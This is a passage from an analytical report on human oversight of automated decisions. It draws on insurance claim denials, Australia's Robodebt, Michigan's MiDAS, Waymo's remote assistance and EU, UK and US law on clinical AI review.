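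The evidence from aviation is stronger on the loss of skills than on how to remedy it. In a reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying skills. Manual flying is a physical skill, so the comparison fits colonoscopy better than reading a patient's record. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

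### If the machine stays better

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He now thinks they rarely need to, because the technology has improved enough to handle many of those complications (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Van de Sande and colleagues describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and give more attention to other work. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

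The reply holds only if AI makes care better overall, which the Polish study did not find. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials did find a benefit, with adenoma detection 8.1 percentage points higher with AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstate this benefit, because exposure to AI may have made the doctors in the comparison groups worse at detecting adenomas without it. If those doctors' detection rate had fallen by six points, the gain over their original rate would be only about two points.

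Even a gain of two points would outweigh the harm from occasional outages. If the AI failed on one day in 100 and detection dropped by six points that day, the average loss would be 0.06 points. But the average matters less where work can't wait. A clinic can postpone routine renewals for a day, but an emergency department has to read brain scans immediately, even if its doctors have lost some of their skill.

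New diseases are a more serious problem. If the AI classifies patients with an unfamiliar illness as ordinary, it will release their cases without a flag. Reviewers who still read ordinary cases have a better chance of noticing that something has changed. Simulation can't prepare reviewers for an unknown illness, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for unknown faults.

A faulty update can make the AI worse than the people it replaced, at least for a while. To discover this, a hospital needs people who can judge, without the AI's help, the cases people no longer review. They also face a problem Bainbridge identified. If the hospital adopted the AI because its judgement was better than theirs, a disagreement with it does not show who is right until the patient's outcome is known.

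Not every doctor has to keep every skill for this purpose. A hospital could give a small group regular practice on ordinary cases and have them check random samples, especially after updates. Whether this group could also cover a long outage depends on how much work they would have to take over. If the 10,000 renewals arrived each month, two full-time doctors could handle them at the Portuguese pace, but a screening programme that had halved its radiologists' reading would need far more people.

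## Insurance claims, public benefits and driverless cars

Health insurers, benefit agencies and robotaxi companies have also had to decide which automated decisions need human involvement. Insurers mostly let software approve payments and send proposed refusals to a doctor. Agencies in Australia and Michigan used software to accuse people of owing money, with little human checking. Robotaxi companies keep staff on duty to help when a car's software has low confidence in what to do. All three have used these arrangements on a larger scale than AI prescribing has reached so far.

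### How a claim reaches a doctor

Suppose the lisinopril patient's clinic repeats the potassium test and bills the insurer $40. Software checks that the patient was insured that day, that the billing codes are valid and that nobody has already billed for the test. It then checks whether the insurer covers the test for the diagnosis on the claim. If the claim passes every check, the insurer pays without anyone looking at it. If the diagnosis isn't on the insurer's list for that test, the software may propose a denial and send it to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer.

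According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, American health insurers process more than 5 billion claims a year. At a large insurer, an AI-assisted system may produce thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the most complex cases, look over the others for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records a name and a time. The article comes from a company that sells technology to insurers and so has an interest in finding fault with current practice.

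In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated PxDx, a system the insurer Cigna used to check the procedure and diagnosis on each claim against a list of accepted pairs. Claims that did not match went to a medical director to deny. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine tests, and that patients had already received the care by the time of the review. Even so, a patient could still have to pay the bill.

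At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Automation bias was hardly a factor, because nobody can compare a claim with a patient's medical history in 1.2 seconds.

### Software may approve, but a clinician must deny

Several American states have responded with **asymmetric review**, which lets software approve a request but requires a clinician to refuse one. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another professional competent in the clinical issue must decide. Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. As Knight explains, it requires a medical director to review each denial individually before an insurer refuses a claim or a request for advance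 approval on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Washington also forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for refusing advance approval, and Texas and Maryland have similar laws, according to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*.

The rule reserves doctors' time for decisions where an error would hurt the patient. If software wrongly approves the $40 potassium test, the insurer loses $40 and spreads the cost over everyone's premiums, but if it wrongly refuses an operation, the patient may go without it. The rule also saves a lot of work, because an insurer whose software can approve 9,000 of 10,000 requests needs doctors for only the other 1,000.

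The policy that the AMA adopted in June 2026 may go further. It opposes the use of autonomous or semiautonomous AI "in place of physician review in coverage determinations", TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports. Read literally, that covers approvals as well as denials, though Whyte explained the policy in terms of plans that use AI to "deny or delay care". The AMA also wants clinical review tools audited every year and after significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines. In its 2025 survey, 61% of physicians were concerned about insurers' growing use of AI. A ban on automatic approvals would slow patients' care without protecting them from wrongful refusals, so the narrower state laws seem better designed.

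Asymmetric review doesn't guarantee careful review. Cigna's doctors did sign each denial, so a law that required only a physician's decision could allow the same practice. Arizona requires individual review, which seems to rule out signing denials 50 at a time. But an insurer could still give its doctors 20 seconds for each denial unless regulators check how long the reviews take.

The time a doctor spends on each review also affects how many denials an insurer proposes. If a medical director costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50, and the insurer would do better to pay a $10 claim than to review and refuse it. A 1.2-second review costs 5 cents, so refusing almost any claim saves the insurer money. A rule that made doctors take five minutes would therefore protect patients with small claims even if the doctors never caught an error. A patient who needs a month in a nursing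 home would gain much less from the rule, because $12.50 is trivial beside that bill, and would still depend on the doctor's judgment.

An insurer should also be able to show what the doctor knew. Knight reports that most plans can produce a log entry for a disputed denial, but far fewer can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation as they stood when the claim was denied. Without these records, an auditor can't tell whether a careful doctor would have decided differently.

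### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth is fighting a lawsuit about whether its doctors really made such decisions. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Even an excellent prediction is a poor limit, because if the program correctly predicts that half of a group of similar patients will be ready to go home within 17 days, the other half will need longer.

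The suit, which began in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth used the program to deny care to Medicare Advantage patients in breach of their insurance agreements. Medicare Advantage plans are private, but the US public insurance programme for older people pays for them. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. The surviving claims focus on the company's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

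The plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. Among 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, with nobody re-examining the other 9,980. The reversal rate can't be applied to all the denials, because patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal. The lack of an appeal doesn't show that a denial was sound, either. Independent doctors could estimate how many of the denials were mistakes by reviewing a random sample of them.

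Nearly three years after the suit began, the court has not decided whether the allegations are true or provided any remedy to the patients described in it. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its AI-driven claims process, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence about premiums, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

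### Medicare tries it

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 CMS, the agency in charge, began a six-year test called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to assess requests for a short list of treatments that CMS thinks doctors overuse, and a qualified clinician must review every denial. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicts a modest effect in the first year because few patients use these treatments.

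Early figures from Texas suggest that review by clinicians changes outcomes. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician had reviewed the rest. So of every 100 requests, about 38 went to a physician, who approved 22. Reviewers who reverse more than half of the proposed refusals are clearly doing more than signing them in batches. The figures cover one state for a short period, and some of the 22 may have been approved only because the doctor's office sent a missing document. They also show that the first step delayed care for many patients, either wrongly or for reasons that were later resolved.

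EFF, a digital rights group, sued CMS and obtained about 1,000 pages of records, which make the programme look worse. Two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Companies often missed the 72-hour target for a reply, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. The records don't show how many of the refusals were wrong.

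CMS pays these companies a share of the savings from reduced spending, which works against careful review. DLA Piper (2026) reports that CMS believes this won't encourage improper denials, because it monitors the companies and can cut their pay or remove them. But EFF found that poor quality scores reduce payment by only 5% to 10%. Companies also lose the payment for any denial reversed on appeal. If a company wrongly refuses 100 requests and doctors successfully appeal ten, it still earns money on the other 90, less any quality penalty.

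One company, Innovaccer, told CMS a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was. This was a sensible fallback under asymmetric review, because any mistakes would cost Medicare money but would not deny patients treatment. Yet in March doctors in Ohio, Innovaccer's state, complained of waits of several weeks, and some described patients in severe pain. A rule about who may refuse requests does not help patients who are still waiting for an answer. California's law is stronger on paper here because it also prohibits AI from delaying care on medical grounds.

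In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the WISeR programme counted as a rule that Congress could repeal, and Democrats introduced a resolution to repeal it.

### Debts that nobody checked

Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system reversed the insurers' rule by automating the harmful decision and leaving the accused person to find someone to undo it. Both systems relied mainly on fixed rules, which would have been much easier to inspect than a modern AI model.

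Robodebt looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office had only annual totals. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as each fortnight's income. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. The software would spread the A$26,000 over the whole year, count A$1,000 of income for every fortnight on benefits, and calculate a debt.

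Government staff had investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year. The automated scheme raised that to about 20,000 a week by making recipients prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. The government said in early 2017 that about one in five people who received its letters owed nothing once they had explained. Many others couldn't explain or didn't try. In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

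From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. When employers' records didn't match a claim, the system sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take both from wages and tax refunds.

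The state later rechecked 62,784 of the fraud findings, as Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

The findings with human involvement were wrong about half as often as those without it. Staff may have corrected some errors, or they may have handled different kinds of cases. Either way, a human check that leaves 44% of fraud findings wrong is far too weak for such a serious accusation.

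Appeals corrected individual cases in both Michigan and Australia, but they were slow to correct the system. Many people in Michigan learned they had been accused of fraud only when the state took their money, after the 30-day appeal period had ended. The state stopped making automatic fraud findings in 2015, after claimants sued. In Australia, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in 2017 that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal such rulings to a higher court, so they stayed unpublished and did not bind other cases. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

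A small random check would have exposed MiDAS within days, because 85% of its automatic findings were wrong and a reviewer who investigated ten at random would almost certainly have found several mistakes. In Australia, however, a royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned officials before the scheme began that income averaging was unlawful. Sampling protects people only if someone with the power to stop the system acts on the results. Australia's government had a reason not to, because it had counted the expected debts as savings in its budget.

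### What a remote assistant does

Driverless cars come closest to pure review by exception. Nobody approves each turn, and the car asks for help when it meets something it can't interpret confidently. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, explained the process to Senator Edward Markey in a letter of February 2026, which the senator published with Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a reply from a driverless truck company. For a car that finds its lane blocked, it goes roughly like this:

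1. The car sends a request to a pool of remote assistants and keeps trying to solve the problem itself. Waymo says it usually succeeds before anyone answers.
2. An assistant with training for that kind of request looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path, usually within seconds.
3. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors show, and can delay or reject it.
4. The assistant returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

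Most companies don't let remote assistants steer, but Tesla lets them drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Its reports to the federal road safety agency include five low-speed collisions after a remote assistant had taken control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. These collisions resemble cases in which a doctor wrongly overrides an AI, though it isn't known how often the assistants got a car out of trouble.

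In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. China long required about one for every three, according to Human Progress, which takes Waymo's ratio as evidence that its cars handle the vast majority of driving situations alone. At that ratio nobody is watching each car, but the cars could still be asking for help often. If a request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants on duty around the clock could answer about 1.4 million a week, or 3.5 for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, though the actual number could be anywhere below that.

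*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven driverless-car companies the senator asked refused to disclose how often remote assistants step in. Without that figure, the public can't judge how much the cars' good safety record depends on human help. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

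The same report from the senator's office describes a case in which the arrangement's two-way check failed. Federal investigators found that an assistant had given a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car could have rejected the advice but followed it.

### When hundreds of cars asked at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these confirmations as a precaution early in its service. The confirmations had worked in smaller power cuts.

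Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission the details. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They managed well for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual number, answers slowed, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. Its cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, which some reports mistook for the number of cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to collect the rest. Not every stop involved a dark signal, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

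As those numbers suggest, the cars were mostly capable, but they all needed help for the same reason. If the 829 cars had each sent one 30-second request at the same moment, 70 assistants with no other work would have needed about six minutes to answer them all. A car that got its answer could then meet another dark signal at the next junction and send another request, making the queue longer again. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure".

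People other than Waymo's customers suffered most. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others blocked fire crews, including one on its way to the substation, and seven incidents involved public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The hotline was a safeguard for such events, but this one overwhelmed it. Most of the reports reached the city between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because the cars were still on the streets.

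Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they request help less often. This should shorten the queue, and the 7,000 successful crossings suggest that many of the requests were unnecessary. It also means fewer human checks in a blackout, when pedestrians and other drivers may behave oddly. Zoox, a rival owned by Amazon, says in its letter to Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and can take robotaxis out of service when the assistants have too much to do.

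California has also tightened its rules. Companies must now answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds, and officials can order cars out of an area electronically, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Remote assistants need training and a driving licence, and those who drive a car remotely also need a permit, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

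None of this helps when a car doesn't recognise that something is unusual. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its freeways after several incidents. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes one in which police officers were weaving across all the lanes to hold back traffic and a Waymo tried to drive past them. More assistants can't prevent a mistake like that unless the car requests help.

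### Which lessons carry over to medicine

These systems differ in what happens after a mistake, which matters more for medicine than the technology they use.

| Decision | Can someone undo a mistake? | Who bears it? | Can that person object? | Do hard cases arrive together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's approval | Usually, since only money is at stake | Insurer, then premium payers | Yes, the insurer can audit | Seldom |
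| Insurer's denial | The bill, yes; missed care, often not | Patient | Yes, but few do | Yes, when the rules change |
| Benefit debt | The money, yes, but often years later | Claimant | Yes, with difficulty | Yes, one rule affects everyone |
| Robotaxi's stop | Usually within minutes | Passengers and other road users | Only by reaching the company | Yes, in a blackout |
| AI prescription renewal | Not after the drug does harm | Patient | Only if something seems wrong | Possibly, if a records system fails |

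Medicine can't simply copy the insurers' rule of leaving approvals to software. The rule is safe for insurers because a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong approval, but in prescribing the reverse is often true. If a doctor had to review only the AI's refusals, the lisinopril patient's renewal would go to the pharmacy unreviewed. The NHS skin cancer service follows the insurers' rule by having dermatologists check only the lesions that the software suspects, so they don't review any cancers it misses. A hospital therefore has to work out which wrong answer does more harm, and that may vary from drug to drug.

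Who pays for the unreviewed mistakes also matters. An insurer whose software approves too many claims loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to look for the fault. Australia's government and the WISeR companies had less reason to look, because they stood to gain from errors against the people they assessed. Unless the law makes it pay for the harm, a company that sells AI prescription renewals at $4 each is more like them than like the insurer, because it earns its fee whether or not the drug is still safe.

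Hard cases could arrive together in medicine too. Doctronic's system sent 28% of requests to a physician in its first five months. If the prescription network it consults went down and it had to send them all, the physicians' work would more than triple in a day. A car that can't get an answer stops, which is dangerous if it blocks an ambulance. Withholding a prescription can also be dangerous, for example when a patient runs out of a heart drug. Utah's pharmacists can already give some of these patients an emergency refill while the request waits for a doctor, which is a better fallback.

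## What the law requires of human review

Few laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States require a person to examine every output of a medical AI system. Most clinical uses require only that someone can step in, or that the patient can ask for a person. One of the main exceptions, which is older than AI, is that American and British law require a licensed professional to authorise prescriptions for drugs like lisinopril. This is why Doctronic needed a waiver from Utah. Some American states have also begun to require human review for particular uses of AI, such as insurance denials and psychotherapy.

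### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, as well as systems that triage emergency patients or assess who qualifies for public health services. Article 14 sets the rules for human oversight of high-risk systems in five paragraphs:

1. The developer must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use.
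2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.
3. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build them into the system or specify them for the hospital to carry out.
4. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely.
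5. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities have some exceptions.

The fifth paragraph is the best evidence that Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output of a medical system, because legislators explicitly required such approval only for face recognition. The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, but not how often they must do it. In Baum and Laux's terms, a switch can be enough without a gate.

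Because oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the law could still in some cases require human approval before an AI acts. The power to reverse an output does little good once a patient has taken a dangerous drug. A hospital that let AI give such drugs without someone approving each dose first would struggle to show that its oversight matched the risk.

Article 26 separately requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is more demanding than the clause on automation bias, which requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of AI training, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

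None of this applies to medical AI yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those for emergency triage, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

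Until then, medical device law governs these products in Europe, and it already allows some autonomy. ChestLink obtained certification under that law to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A decision that uses health data also needs either explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest.

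A hospital that relies on consent must let the patient obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The GDPR therefore permits a form of review by exception, in which a person reviews the case when the patient asks.

Most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) points out that the clinician's involvement is meant to protect patients but can also weaken their legal claim to an explanation, even if the clinician just deferred to the AI.

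The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German company that rates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, which would leave applicants without protection.

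The same reasoning could apply to medicine. If a company scores patients for a hospital's specialist programme and staff reject nearly everyone with a low score, the score might count as the decision, even though a doctor signs every rejection. But the ruling concerned a separate company and a contract with a lender, and the Court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much. The rate of agreement can't settle the question either, since doctors might follow 99% of an AI's recommendations after checking that they were sound or without checking them at all.

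### Britain's looser rule and its exception for health data

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have been freer to automate significant decisions that don't use health data or other sensitive information. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

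The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. European data protection authorities had already said in guidance that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22, and the definition puts that idea into statute.

For health data, the old restriction largely remains. A significant decision based even partly on such data can be solely automated only if the patient explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. The NHS services in which DERM discharges patients from the urgent skin cancer pathway probably fall under this stricter rule if no clinician is meaningfully involved, because a photograph of a suspicious mole is health data and the discharge could seriously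 affect the patient. These services would then need to meet one of these conditions as well as have evidence that DERM is accurate.

### What the FDA exempts

American device law asks a different question, which is whether the software needs the FDA's permission at all. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, it must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
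2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, reports and test results.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The lisinopril patient's potassium result shows where the line falls:

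| What the software does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the signal from a blood sample into a potassium result | Device | It analyses a signal from a laboratory test |
| Warns a doctor that the recorded potassium is too high for lisinopril | Exempt | It uses a recorded result, and the doctor can check the basis |
| Advises the patient directly | Device | The exemption covers only software for professionals |
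| Renews the prescription itself | Device | It replaces the professional's judgment |

The second row closely follows one of the FDA's examples, a warning about low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. The last row is an inference from the third condition. Software that counts as a device doesn't always need prior permission, because the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk products. But a state waiver like Utah's cannot exempt a company from federal device law.

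The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing the software's purpose, the information it needs, how it works and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected data. For the lisinopril patient, it could include a note that the software found no recent potassium result.

The FDA does not accept that a doctor can independently review recommendations for time-critical decisions. It reasons that automation bias increases when there isn't enough time to consider other information. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore go unregulated, but not if it predicts that risk for the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes, however, that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

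A reviewer can lack time because of the workload as well as the task, but the guidance considers only the task. A prescription renewal isn't urgent, yet a doctor with 250 of them to check in a day has about two minutes for each. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA assumes a professional who is "expected to have sufficient time and training", but nobody has to confirm that real users have either. The FDA says developers may need to test whether users can understand the basis for a recommendation, but only in some cases.

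The new guidance also makes it easier for doctors to sign off in a hurry. Software that gives a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list of options can now avoid FDA enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA first issued the revision on 6 January without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

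Another federal change may leave reviewers with less information. A rule that takes effect on 28 December 2026 ends the requirement for certified health records software to disclose "source attributes", the details of how a decision support tool was developed and tested. The rule also drops requirements to manage the tool's risks, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Developers who want the FDA exemption still have a reason to explain their tools, but hospitals may have to ask for these details in contracts with other suppliers.

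### How an autonomous device gets permission

The maker of software that analyses images or replaces a doctor's judgment usually has to apply to the FDA before the software can reach patients. If a similar device is already on the market, the maker can seek clearance by showing that the new one is substantially equivalent. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

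The FDA authorized IDx-DR, the diabetic eye screening system, through the De Novo pathway in 2018. The decision also set conditions for later devices of the same type, including clinical performance data, user training and a plan for judging which software changes could affect safety. The FDA has since cleared other eye screening systems as equivalents.

For these devices, the FDA relies on evidence about the whole system instead of a doctor's approval of each result. Its permission covers only the use that the maker applied for. A company whose mammography software is cleared as an aid to radiologists can't market it as a replacement for them without new evidence and a new FDA decision. Limiting a device to a fixed purpose is therefore an important safeguard, but it is harder to apply this limit to a general chatbot that can discuss any illness.

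### State laws on clinical AI

The FDA regulates products, but the states license professionals and regulate most of what happens in a clinic. Apart from insurance laws and Utah's temporary waivers, their recent laws on clinical AI fall into four main types:

| Type of law | Example | Must a person review each case? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling patients about AI | California's AB 3030, on AI-written messages about a patient's health | No, but a message that a licensed provider has read and reviewed needs no AI notice |
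| Reviewing what AI produces | Texas's SB 1188, on AI used for diagnosis | Yes, the practitioner must review all records created with AI |
| Limiting one kind of care | Illinois's 2025 law on AI in psychotherapy | Yes, a licensed professional must approve treatment plans, and AI may not conduct therapy |
| Protecting professional titles | California's AB 489 | No, but an AI product may not imply that a licensed professional is providing the care |

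The California law on messages gives hospitals a reason to have a person read each one, because only unread messages must carry a notice that AI wrote them and instructions for contacting a person. Unfortunately, this may leave patients without either when a message is faulty. In the simulation with AI-drafted replies, many doctors sent faulty messages unedited, and a real patient who received one would see neither the notice nor the instructions.

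The Illinois law is the clearest example of a rule that a human must approve every AI decision before it takes effect. It suits psychotherapy, which depends on conversation, better than it would suit mammography. But it may stop some people from getting help when no therapist is available.

### Who gets paid for the review

Payment rules affect whether a hospital can afford careful review, though they neither require nor forbid it. In July 2026 CMS proposed a Medicare payment category for outpatient care called "Software as a Medical Service". It would cover software that uses algorithms to analyse patient data and produce a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation, according to Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*. Medicare would temporarily place these services in payment groups for new technology and pay for them separately, as Reed Smith's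 *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* explains. A fuller plan is promised for the following year, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026).

CMS released the final rule on 4 November. Vektor Medical (2026) announced that, under the rule, CMS will pay separately for its heart-mapping software from January 2027, through one of the new-technology groups. This is consistent with the proposal, but the announcement doesn't mention Software as a Medical Service, so it doesn't prove that CMS adopted the whole category. Vektor's software informs a physician before a procedure and does not act by itself.

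Under the AMA's billing codes, a physician or other qualified professional must interpret and report the output of an assistive service, but not that of an autonomous one. Autonomous retinal screening already has its own code. The AMA's proposal for "clinically meaningful algorithmic analyses" would let hospitals bill for more work of this kind, including analyses of scans, laboratory results and heart recordings. National Law Review cautions that a billing code doesn't replace FDA clearance, and that other laws may still require human oversight of a service that the codes classify as autonomous.

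If a hospital receives the same payment for an AI analysis whether or not a doctor checks it, five-minute checks at $12.50 each, as in the insurance example, would add $125,000 in costs and no income for 10,000 analyses. If the billing code instead required a doctor's interpretation but no minimum effort, the hospital could meet the requirement with ten-second signatures for about $4,200. Neither rule rewards careful review, but Medicare could pay separately for the doctor's time in cases that need it, or for sampling and follow-up by the hospital.

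Medicare has stricter rules for remote monitoring, in which devices send readings from patients at home. The billing practitioner must remain meaningfully involved, and CMS says that services without practitioner oversight should not be billed, according to National Law Review's *CMS Finalizes Remote Monitoring Guardrails for 2027*. From 2029, clinical staff who do the monitoring must also be direct employees of the practitioner or practice. These rules specify who must be involved but don't measure whether anyone notices a dangerous reading.

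### Fifty signatures in ten seconds

If a doctor approved an AI's clinical decisions as quickly as the former Cigna doctor signed insurance denials, the laws would probably apply as follows:

| Law | Would the signatures be enough? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once it applies | Possibly, if the doctor could override the system, though the hospital may have failed to provide enough support |
| GDPR | Probably not, so the decisions could count as solely automated |
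| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Probably not, because the involvement was not meaningful |
| FDA exemption | Yes, since it depends on the software's design and purpose, not on how a doctor uses it |
| Illinois psychotherapy law | Doubtful, but the law sets no minimum time for a review |

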